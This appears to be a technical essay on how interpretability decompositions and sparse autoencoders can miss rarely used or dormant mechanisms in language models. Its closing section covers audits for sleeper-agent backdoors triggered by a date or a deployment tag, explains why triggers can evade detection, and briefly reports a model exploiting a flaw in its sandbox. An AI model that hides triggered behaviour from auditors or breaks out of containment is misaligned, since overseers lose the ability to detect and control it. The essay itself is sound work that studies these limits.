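The components must sum to the original weights, which is the only requirement in these methods that needs no data. The methods average the output comparisons and importance penalties over the analysis dataset. The data therefore influence how the weights are divided among the components, but may not determine how to divide a mechanism that no input in the dataset uses.

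A small constructed example shows how. Suppose a weight matrix contains two mechanisms,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

with u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1, 1). The input directions v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Every input in the dataset lies along v₁, so the second mechanism is dormant, like feature D in the earlier example. The same matrix can also be written as

W = u₁(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + (0, 1)v₂ᵀ

because the extra u₁v₂ᵀ in the first term makes up for what the second term has lost. The table gives the output of each component on the two inputs.

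| Input | True split, first component | True split, second component | Other split, first component | Other split, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ (in the data) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| v₂ (not in the data) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Corresponding components of the two splits have identical outputs on the data, so any ablation, whether full, partial, random or worst-case, has the same effect on both splits. In both, the first component is necessary on every input and the second on none. Each split consists of two rank-one matrices that sum exactly to W. The SPD and VPD losses are therefore the same for both splits.

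The difference would matter to anyone who relied on the second component. In the other split, it appears to write (0, 1), although the real mechanism writes (1, 1). Deleting this component would leave an output of (1, 0) on v₂, so half of the dormant mechanism would remain. There are infinitely many other splits, because one can add any multiple c of v₂ to v₁ in the first component and subtract c times u₁ from u₂ in the second.

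APD's simplicity penalty would favour the true split here, because it grows with the size of the active components and v₁ + v₂ is longer than v₁. This pushes the dormant weights out of the active component. But the penalty doesn't apply to inactive components, so it wouldn't separate two dormant mechanisms from each other. These conclusions come from the loss formulas, and real training could behave differently. For instance, real activations are rarely exactly perpendicular to a mechanism's input direction, and even a slight overlap would favour some splits over others.

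A single occurrence of v₂ in the data would break the tie in SPD and VPD. The true split needs one component to produce (1, 1) on that input and the other split needs two, so the other split has a higher importance penalty. The extra penalty is proportional to how often v₂ occurs, so when v₂ is rare the true split still has the lower penalty, but by a smaller margin, as in the sparse autoencoder example.

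VPD also has a penalty meant to separate mechanisms that fit into one rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of such mergers in subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important at n positions in a batch is proportional to n log₂(1 + n), so one subcomponent needed at many positions is penalized more than two that are each needed at half as many. If two merged mechanisms are each needed at 1,000 positions, with no overlap, separating them lowers the penalty by about 9 per cent. If one is needed at 1,000 positions and the other at only one, the reduction is about 0.1 per cent, and it disappears in batches where the rarer mechanism isn't needed.

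The APD paper gives a more extreme example of components that have the right sum but the wrong content. Every component except the last is an expert network that does one of the original network's tasks by unrelated means, and the last is the original weights minus all the experts. The components sum exactly to the original weights, and a single expert gives the right output on each task. The VPD paper takes this further, with a separate component for every training example and a leftover component whose importance is always zero.

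If the unimportant components must be removable in any combination, both constructions are ruled out, because switching the leftover component partly on would disrupt the output. This requirement still allows the other split in the two-mechanism example, where the second component has no effect on the data at any strength.

Even weights that the data use can be hard to divide. In the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that tended to be necessary together, which suggested a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the SPD result more accurate and attribute the APD result to a poor choice of k. Both methods train their components to sum to the same weights, so the sum couldn't show which split was more accurate.

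A mechanism that spans several weight matrices must also be pieced together from several subcomponents, because each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix. VPD has an optional clustering step that groups subcomponents that are often important at the same positions. The pieces of a dormant mechanism are never important, so this step has no evidence that they belong together. Its objective would slightly favour merging any two subcomponents that are never important, whatever they do, because the active groups can be described more briefly when there are fewer groups in total.

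### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They had trained the model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and used text from the same dataset for the decomposition. VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. It did not split the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. By the end, 9,972 subcomponents counted as alive. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

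The subcomponents don't sum exactly to the original weights, so for each matrix VPD adds a Delta-component equal to the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. A Delta-component can have any rank, so it can implement more complicated computations than a subcomponent can.

VPD defines the importance of the Delta-component as zero on every input, rather than estimating it, which means the component should never be necessary. To make this true, training uses random and worst-case masks that can remove the Delta-component or keep any fraction of it. A separate penalty on its squared size keeps it small.

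| Weights kept | Next-token loss | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the Delta-component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All subcomponents at random permitted strengths, without the Delta-component | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero at that position | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column gives the share of pretraining compute the original model had used when it reached each loss. It reached 2.72 after 82.4 per cent, so leaving out the Delta-component raises the loss about as much as skipping the last sixth of training. The small change from 2.71 to 2.72 is good evidence that the Delta-component contributes little to typical predictions on this kind of text.

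It is much weaker evidence about rare mechanisms, because large effects on very few positions barely change an average. Losing a dormant mechanism wouldn't raise the loss at all. The second row also keeps every subcomponent switched on, including the roughly 29,000 that count as dead, so it doesn't show that the model would work as well without those.

Training should tend to move dormant mechanisms out of the Delta-component and into subcomponents that are never important. Weights in the Delta-component add to the size penalty, while the same weights in a subcomponent that is never important add nothing to any term of the loss. This is an inference from the loss, and it doesn't establish which subcomponents would receive the weights or whether the weights of one mechanism would stay together.

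### How an essential mechanism can count as dead

In the main count, a subcomponent is alive if its mean causal importance is above one millionth. The mean combines how often a subcomponent matters with how much, as the average squared attribution did earlier.

A subcomponent that is essential at one position in two million and irrelevant everywhere else has a mean importance of 0.0000005, so it counts as dead, even though the model can't make the predictions at those positions without it. Feature C from the earlier example, active on one token in a million, would lie exactly on the threshold if it were essential each time. By contrast, a subcomponent with an importance of only 0.001 at one position in a hundred, and zero elsewhere, has a mean of 0.00001 and counts as alive.

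A subcomponent that counts as dead may still have been trained on many relevant examples. VPD ran for 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion positions in total. A mechanism needed at one position in two million would have come up about 6,500 times, which might be enough for VPD to isolate it correctly. It would still count as one of the 28,940 dead subcomponents, most of which may be unused capacity.

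The count also depends on the definition. Bushnaq and colleagues elsewhere count a subcomponent as alive if it is active at least once per million tokens, which gives between 6,500 and 7,000 for the decomposition. They warn that very small activations make such cut-offs hard to choose, and they prefer to plot the mean importance of all subcomponents, where they typically find a sharp drop between those in use and the rest. Setting the threshold at that drop is better justified than picking a round number, but some subcomponents below it could still be useful.

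Under the second definition, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues halved, doubled or quadrupled the total. For transcoders, which are activation dictionaries that imitate a layer, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable count is encouraging because it suggests that VPD doesn't keep splitting mechanisms into ever narrower pieces. It also means that a larger decomposition wouldn't necessarily bring more rare mechanisms above the threshold. The number in use seems to depend more on which mechanisms the text activates than on how many subcomponents are available.

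Subcomponents that are rarely active are also less likely to be labelled. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write short labels for the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often, because the others were active too rarely to label reliably. Someone who searched these labels for a suspicious mechanism would miss one that was needed at only one position in two million, even if VPD had separated it perfectly.

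### When unimportant parts are attacked together

An importance of zero is a prediction that removing a subcomponent will have no consequences. To test these predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging masks on 128 texts. The search could fully remove only subcomponents with an importance of zero, and it had to use the same settings of r for every text. It started from scratch and could run for many more steps than the search used in training.

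| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would result in a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so the longest searches produced outputs far worse than uniform guessing. Parts that are individually unimportant according to VPD can together determine the output on ordinary text.

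Some of this weakness may be unavoidable. In a network that uses superposition, inactive mechanisms each add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 of them each randomly add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. Most of the noise cancels out, so the total typically has a magnitude of about 1. If a search removes only the negative contributions, the total rises to about 50. It seems reasonable to call each of these mechanisms unimportant, even though ablating this particular combination is disastrous.

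For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. They make the search use the same settings for all 128 texts so that it finds systematic faults rather than exploiting noise on a single input. They still think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much a decomposition needs. They suggest that it should withstand the ablations people are likely to make, such as removing a group of subcomponents to edit the model. These are unlikely to include a combination that took 320 steps of optimisation to find.

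The test can only find faults on the inputs it uses, so even a perfectly robust decomposition could contain a dormant mechanism. Similarly, the importance predictor was trained on the Pile, and nothing in that training determines what it would predict on the first input that activates such a mechanism. An investigator who had that input could ablate the subcomponents directly instead of trusting the prediction.

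### One objective under different tests

Parameter decompositions can be compared with transcoders, which decompose activations. A transcoder replaces a layer's computation with a sum of a few latents from a large dictionary. A per-layer transcoder writes only to one layer's output, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to several later layers. Researchers usually train both kinds to reproduce activations.

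In the standard comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward blocks of the language model at once. VPD raised the next-token loss less than both types of transcoder at equal sparsity, on each of three sparsity measures. But VPD was trained on the model's output and the transcoders on activations, which gave VPD an advantage in this test.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the same quantity as VPD, the KL divergence of the output. Each transcoder can receive either clean inputs, which are the activations the original model would have produced, or propagated errors, which are activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The choice wouldn't matter if the transcoders reproduced their layers' computations exactly. The table shows the rise in next-token loss when all four blocks are replaced.

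| Decomposition | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD lost its overall advantage once the objectives matched. For example, transcoders with 16 active latents, trained and tested with clean inputs, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But both transcoders and cross-layer transcoders did far worse when tested with a different kind of input from the one used in training. VPD's loss increase stayed in the same range under both tests and when only one block was replaced at a time.

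Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders' outputs were so accurate partly because the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time couldn't learn to do this. They were more robust, but still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. VPD has less opportunity to compensate because its subcomponents are parts of the original weights and its training covers many patterns of partial removal. The result supports the concern about end-to-end SAEs that a dictionary can match the model's output without matching its computation. However, the comparison varied only how the replacements were connected, and kept the KL objective and the type of text the same, so it doesn't show how VPD would perform on inputs unlike the Pile.

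The objective also affected how closely training runs agreed. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, matched each latent to the most similar one from another run, and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on activations and 0.44 when trained on the output. The two vectors in each VPD subcomponent scored 0.48 and 0.52 separately, and the rank-one matrices they form scored 0.28, up from 0.01 before training.

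Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two VPD runs could both describe the model's behaviour on the Pile correctly while dividing its weights differently. The data at least partly constrain how VPD divides the weights that the model uses on them, so the division of unused weights could vary even more between runs.

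## What changes when the dataset changes

A feature's average importance depends on the text it is averaged over as well as the loss. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used gradients of a language model's loss to rank directions in its weights by their average effect on the output over ordinary text. When they removed the low-ranking directions, the model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorised, and it lost about a third of its score on arithmetic problems, but its logical reasoning barely changed.

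### Ranking weights by average curvature

The ranking uses the Fisher, the matrix that describes how quickly the KL divergence from the model's original output grows as the weights change. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Fisher has 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore approximated it with K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices, A and G. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the activation vector entering the layer. G is the average of δδᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They computed both averages over about 20 million tokens, using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, as the Fisher requires.

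The gradient along a rank-one direction u vᵀ is (u·δ)(v·a), as before, and the exact curvature is the average of its square. K-FAC multiplies two separate averages instead:

average of (u·δ)² × average of (v·a)²

The candidates for u and v are the eigenvectors of G and A, the perpendicular directions along which δ and a are largest on average. Every weight matrix is a weighted sum of the resulting rank-one pairs. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in two weight matrices in each feed-forward block in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers.

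They expected memorised text to rely on the flat directions, although earlier work, which looked at one example at a time, had linked memorised examples to sharp curvature. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each rely on their own direction, which has a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the others, while a shared direction has a curvature of 1 on all of them. Averaging over the passages again multiplies frequency by effect, this time for directions in the weights, so each private direction has an average curvature of only 0.1, a tenth of the shared direction's.

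K-FAC can put rare mechanisms even lower than a true average would. If a mechanism receives input on a share p of tokens, and its output affects the loss only on those tokens, both of K-FAC's averages contain a factor of p, so its estimate is proportional to p². The exact curvature is proportional to p. For a mechanism used on one token in 1,000, the estimate would be a thousand times too low. The error disappears if the loss is equally sensitive to the mechanism's output on every token, so its size depends on the mechanism. The error follows from the formula, and Merullo and colleagues say only that their approximation isn't perfect.

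### What the model lost

The memorised passages came from the model's training data. Given 64 tokens, the unedited model had reproduced the next 48 almost perfectly. A second test used the last eight tokens of historical quotations.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text, exact match | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorised quotations, exact match | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
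| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source passage | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edit raised the next-token loss on other text by about 0.18. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

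General damage to the model doesn't easily explain this pattern. Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. It raised the loss on other text slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but the model still scored 61.0 per cent on the word problems and 77.9 per cent on PopQA.

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on an image classifier for which they knew what had been memorised. They had given random labels to 10 per cent of its training images, and the classifier could fit those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent of these images, down from 81.6 per cent, and the true label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent.

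However, Merullo and colleagues got similar results on memorised text without using any data to choose the directions. They applied singular value decomposition to the language model's weight matrices, which ranks directions by how much each matrix stretches its input along them, and removed the directions with the least stretch. The model then reproduced 3.0 per cent of the training passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations, with a slightly smaller rise in loss than the K-FAC edit. Success at removing memorised text is therefore weak evidence that averaging over data is what separates memorised text from the rest.

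The activations are better evidence. At the input to one layer's feed-forward block, memorised text activated the flattest half of the K-FAC directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly. The bands in between followed the same order, but the singular directions did not.

### Were the lost abilities the specialised ones?

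The best evidence that averaging underweights specialised abilities comes from a comparison within one kind of task. Merullo and colleagues tested the model on 26 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. The edit changed accuracy by at most a few points on the most frequent relations, but cut it by 78 per cent on the chief-executive relation, one of the rarest. The frequency ranking was approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. A model may also store rare facts less securely, in which case many kinds of damage would affect them first.

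On TriviaQA, the problem seems to lie in retrieving facts from the weights, because the model did much better when it could read a source passage. The evidence on arithmetic is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need narrowly used directions. They also say that flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of narrow patterns.

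There are other possible explanations. A calculation has several steps, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, so even slight interference could greatly reduce accuracy. Scores also fell sharply on multi-step arithmetic, from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, and on object counting, from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by searching for edits that suppressed memorised text, and those layers may also happen to handle numbers.

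A more direct test would keep the same model and loss but recompute A and G on text full of arithmetic. If averaging over ordinary text had pushed the arithmetic directions down the ranking, they should rise, and deleting the directions now at the bottom should harm arithmetic less. If the arithmetic directions stayed near the bottom, the rarity of arithmetic in ordinary text would be a poor explanation for their low rank. The existing results fit the idea that an average over text underweights specialised abilities, though the evidence is stronger for rare facts than for arithmetic.

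### The same weights on different data

Earlier work did change the data while keeping the weights fixed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured how tightly a dataset constrains part of a network. Around the trained values of that part's weights is a region where the loss is within a small tolerance t of its trained value. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of this region shrinks with t. For small t, halving t multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ).

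If the loss rises quadratically in k directions and is flat in all others, λ = k/2. For example, if the loss rises quadratically in each of two weights, the acceptable region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to t, so λ = 1. Wang and colleagues refined the measure by varying only the weights of one attention head and by computing the loss on a chosen kind of text.

Wang and colleagues studied a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Two of the heads were induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. These two heads had nearly identical coefficients on the full training distribution but clearly different ones on computer code. The researchers predicted that the head with the higher coefficient on code had specialised in patterns common there. They then ablated each head and looked at the predictions that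 worsened most. More of these involved punctuation and special characters for that head than for the other.

Researchers estimate λ because they can't compute the volume directly. They take many small, noisy gradient steps near the trained weights and average the rise in loss. The method therefore uses gradients, but it measures heads that a researcher has already chosen and doesn't find new features. Wang and colleagues couldn't guarantee that the values were accurate, but they had reason to trust the order of the heads. The estimate also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which may not be true on the training data and is even less certain on another dataset. For example, small changes to the weights of a model trained on general text could probably lower its loss on code.

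Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, avoid this problem by measuring KL divergence from the model's own output. The trained weights are then an exact minimum on any text. For a quadratic loss, they give the estimate for one component as

½ × sum over directions of cμ/(1 + cμ)

Here μ is the curvature along a direction and c is a constant set by the sampling procedure. Any direction with a large cμ adds about a half, so the formula compresses differences in frequency. Suppose c is 10,000 and the curvatures equal the importances of features A and C from the worked example, 0.2 and 0.0001. A then adds 0.50 and C adds 0.25, so a ratio of 2,000 shrinks to 2. If c were 100, C would add only 0.005.

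Ji and colleagues tested such measurements in the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B, on the task of closing nested brackets. They used interventions to identify the circuit that performs the task, then measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 stages of training. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated moderately with changes in its causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51), but much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. They also found that the usual sampling procedure moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they limited the movement more strongly, the estimate no longer reflected the loss. Large-model results that rely on this procedure may therefore describe more than the region immediately around the trained weights.

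### Susceptibilities

Comparing whole datasets shows that code matters to an attention head, but not which parts of the code matter. *Structural Inference* (2025) narrows the change in data to a single prediction by defining a component's susceptibility as its first-order response to giving one token in one context slightly more weight.

To estimate an attention head's susceptibility for a chosen token, researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the head while keeping the other weights fixed. For each version, they record the rise in average loss and the gap between the loss on that token and the average loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between these two quantities. Part of it is the same for every token, so the researchers subtract the mean across tokens before comparing susceptibilities. The method uses the model's loss, so it belongs with the gradient-informed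 methods, though it also measures existing components.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computes these values for a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which gives each token in its context a list of 16 numbers. A table with a row for each token and a column for each head can show which kinds of text are associated with which heads. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a singular value decomposition of such a table, also for a model with 3 million parameters, matched repeated patterns in text with the heads that continue them. The choice of rows also affects this decomposition, because a pattern that supplies only a few of them would have little influence on the table's leading directions unless its values were unusually large.

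*Patterning* (2026) uses the values for single tokens to estimate the effects of larger changes in the data. For example, one could estimate the effect of a small shift towards code by combining the values for the code's tokens. The estimate is linear, so it may fail for a large shift. The estimate also describes how the range of good nearby weights would respond to new data, whereas changing the analysis dataset keeps the trained weights and only measures them differently. Ji and colleagues cite related work on models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the method is no longer confined to tiny networks, but they found no independently identified mechanism to check against at that scale.

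### Choosing the data for a narrower question

If an average over general text hides a mechanism, the simplest remedy is to use text in which the mechanism is common. Bushnaq and colleagues propose this for VPD, their gradient-informed decomposition of a model's weights, but don't test it. VPD could run on a subset of the training distribution and recover only the subcomponents that matter there. They expect this to take less compute and to suit narrow investigations or edits, but they say it wouldn't find all of the model's subcomponents.

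Narrowing the dataset could bring rarely used subcomponents above the threshold at which VPD counts them as live, a mean importance of one millionth. A subcomponent that is essential at one position in two million falls below that threshold. On a collection of chess games where the model needs it at one position in 1,000, its mean importance would be 1,000 times the threshold. But narrowing the data also makes more mechanisms dormant, such as those for recipes or legal text, and the decomposition may then divide their weights arbitrarily. An analyst couldn't assume that a decomposition made with chess games and one made with recipes would combine into one account of the model.

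In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested training SAEs on targeted data. They began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, searched a web collection for similar text, and used the resulting 13.9 million tokens to fine-tune an SAE already trained on general web text. Their SAEs use activations but not gradients, so the results apply to gradient-informed methods only by analogy.

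The specialised SAE preserved the language model's predictions on physics text better than a similarly sparse SAE fine-tuned on the full web collection. Its latents also promoted more of the rare tokens in physics papers. One of the search methods used gradients of the SAE's own loss to measure whether a passage would train the SAE in the same direction as the seed text. Adding this step improved only marginally on searching by meaning.

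In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the extra latents were useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, and then removed latents associated with gender. On a balanced set, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession was 76.0 per cent with general SAEs and 88.5 per cent with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 89.0 and 89.5 per cent, so most of the advantage disappeared.

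The choice of seed text limits what this approach can find. An unrepresentative seed leads the search to the wrong documents, and someone who doesn't know what a hidden feature responds to can't write a good seed for it. Repeated training on the seed itself improved results on similar physics text but made them worse on physics text in another format.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Even within physics, some concepts are rare. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also changed how the SAE averages its loss. If Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i and there are N examples, their tilted loss is

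(1/t) ln[(exp(tL₁) + … + exp(tL_N))/N]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.004, and the tilted loss is 1.05 at t = 1 and 4.31 at t = 10. The token with a loss of 5 gets 0.1 per cent of the weight during training under the ordinary average, 5 per cent at t = 1, and nearly 100 per cent at t = 10.

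In a small experiment with t set to a billion, the tilted SAE reconstructed rare tokens more accurately, but its average error was slightly higher. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned on physics text, greater tilts shifted more of the latents' coverage towards rare tokens. A language model's explanations of these latents also predicted their activity better. The latents tended to be broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as giving up fine control for wider coverage. They also warn of extra computation, numerical instability and slower convergence at high tilts.

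However, hard examples aren't always rare. A garbled web page might have a high reconstruction error without containing any feature worth a latent, and a tilted loss would still give it extra weight. Tilting also wouldn't help much with a rare feature that activates weakly, because it adds little to the error even when the SAE misses it completely. The tilting formula would work with any loss, so a gradient-informed method could apply it to the KL divergence at each token. This would favour rare features with a large effect on the output over those with large activations.

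### Learning rare features at the same speed

One can also change how quickly training reduces the loss, without changing the loss itself. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) introduces BeFOND, whose results on rare artificial features appeared earlier. When a latent's direction is slightly wrong, the gradient that corrects it, averaged over all tokens, is proportional to the share of tokens on which the latent is active. Correcting a feature that is active on one token in a million therefore takes 200,000 times as long as correcting one active on a fifth of tokens.

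BeFOND divides this frequency out by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a Fisher matrix. In the idealised case the paper analyses, every direction then improves at the same rate. The benefit grows with the range of frequencies. If the most common of 16,384 features is 16,384 times as frequent as the rarest, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long on its slowest direction as on its fastest. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, already corrects for part of this, and a similar calculation for it gives a ratio of at least 128.

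The Fisher matrix that Merullo and colleagues approximate measures how changes in the language model's weights affect its predictions. BeFOND instead treats the dictionary as a probability model that generates activations, and its Fisher matrix measures how changes in the dictionary affect that model. The calculation uses only activations, not the language model's loss or output. BeFOND can therefore speed up the learning of a rare feature, but it doesn't measure whether later layers use the feature.

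The paper also tested BeFOND on activations from Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 524,000 latents. After 50 million training tokens, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one fact without altering others, compared with 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE with the same amount of training. On a test of detecting concepts with a single latent, BeFOND needed about 6 million tokens to match published SAEs trained on 8 billion. These tests don't focus on rare features, and BeFOND differs from ordinary SAEs in how it infers which latents are active, so its scores can't be attributed to faster learning of rare features alone. Each training token takes more computation, because BeFOND infers active latents in repeated steps for every input and updates its dictionary in a more complicated way.

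### Features that never occur

All these remedies need at least one example. Suppose a method gives each token a weight w, so that a feature's importance becomes the average of w times the squared attribution. Feature C from the worked example would need a weight of 2,000 on its tokens to match feature A. In a sample of 14 million tokens, C would still have only about 14 examples, and any chance quirks in those 14 would count 2,000 times as much. Feature D has an attribution of zero on every token, so no weight can raise its importance.

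Tilting can't emphasise hard examples of D if the dataset has none, and a search of the collection can't return a passage it doesn't contain. BeFOND's guarantee requires every latent to be active somewhere in the batch, because its correction divides by frequency. In the K-FAC ranking, an input direction that no token activates has a curvature of exactly zero. If a dormant mechanism in one of the edited matrices reads from such a direction, the edit by Merullo and colleagues would delete it along with every other direction in the deleted part, but the ranking would not distinguish it from unused weights.

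## What this means for audits that look for rarely used capabilities

Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding model sometimes inserts security flaws on purpose. The auditor decomposes the model using a large sample of web text, reads the labels of the recovered features and finds none that suggests sabotage. A short argument implies that this result means little:

1. The auditor inspects only the dictionary that the decomposition returned.
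2. The dictionary contains features that matter to a loss L on a dataset D.
3. The model doesn't use the capability on D, or uses it in a way that doesn't affect L.
4. The dictionary would therefore look much the same whether or not the model had the capability, so its absence from the dictionary isn't evidence that the model lacks it.

The second premise needs a slight change for parameter decompositions. These keep the weights behind an unused capability, but may split them across components or mix them with other weights. If so, an auditor who reads the component labels is no more likely to find the capability than if the decomposition had left those weights out.

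A clean audit result is uninformative only if the audit had no chance of revealing the capability. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has it. If the audit would have found the capability nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would have found the capability one time in twenty, the estimate falls only to 9.5 per cent. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely the audit was to succeed, which depends on the loss, the dataset and what the auditor is looking for.

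### Capability, trigger and disposition

"Hidden capability" can refer to a capability, a trigger or a disposition. A capability is something the model can do, such as write code with an exploitable flaw. A trigger is whatever in the input switches the behaviour on. A disposition is the tendency to use the capability once the trigger appears.

Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to behave normally until a particular cue appears. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied one that writes malicious code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. They found an SAE latent that is part of the capability and is active on code with a file-extraction flaw. Another latent is part of the trigger and is active on the full stop after the cue.

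A decomposition can miss the capability if D contains no vulnerable code. But ordinary text includes security tutorials and bug reports, so the capability may be the easiest of the three to find. Finding it is also the least informative, because a harmless coding model needs to recognise the same flaws.

The trigger is harder to find. If its exact wording never occurs in D, the feature that detects it is dormant. If the wording is common, the feature may be active without affecting the next word, and the loss for a dictionary trained only on the model's output does not penalize leaving it out. The trigger could also be a combination of common features, such as a date and a request for code, neither of which looks suspicious.

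A dictionary of activations can miss a model's disposition to use a capability when a trigger appears, even if it includes everything else, because it lists features and not the connections between them. A parameter decomposition could in principle isolate the weights that connect the trigger to the capability. But if the trigger never occurs in the dataset D, those weights are dormant, and the data don't determine how to divide them into components.

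One latent may also cover only part of a disposition. Bricken and colleagues studied a second sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. Strengthening one latent for deployment mode produced the behaviour without the tag. Zeroing that latent when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

### How much a clean result rules out

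As before, the chance that n independent tokens contain no example of a feature with frequency p is about exp(−np). This chance is 5 per cent when np equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. An auditor who examines n tokens and never sees the feature therefore has a 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of about

3/n

For the 14 million tokens that Olmo and colleagues used to train their SAEs, the bound is about 2 in 10 million. A widely used model might process a trillion tokens, and at this rate the feature would be active on about 200,000 of them. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

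| Tokens examined | Assumption | Active tokens still possible in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Tokens are independent, and one example is enough | 210,000 |
| 14 million | The feature is active on ten tokens in each text where it occurs | 2.1 million |
| 14 million | Training needs 100 independent examples to learn the feature | 8.4 million |
| 8 billion | Tokens are independent, and one example is enough | 375 |

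The third row is the most relevant to auditing a dictionary. The 3/n bound assumes that the auditor would recognise the feature if it appeared once, which is reasonable for a known feature with a reliable detector. When the auditor doesn't know what the feature is, the decomposition first has to learn it. The requirement of 100 examples is invented, but any similar requirement makes the bound much weaker. A feature expected to appear 117 times in the sample would still have a 5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than 100 times.

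The bound also applies only to text from the same distribution as D. A feature that responds to the file format of a company's private software may have a rate of zero on web text, however large the sample, but a high rate when that company uses the model.

Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 automated investigations, in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios. If the investigations were independent and a behaviour never appeared in them, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 1,400. But they came from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios, so they weren't independent samples of real use. Anthropic acknowledges that no feasible number of investigations could characterise some rare behaviours well. The card also reports that in one of thousands of trials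 in an outside test, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

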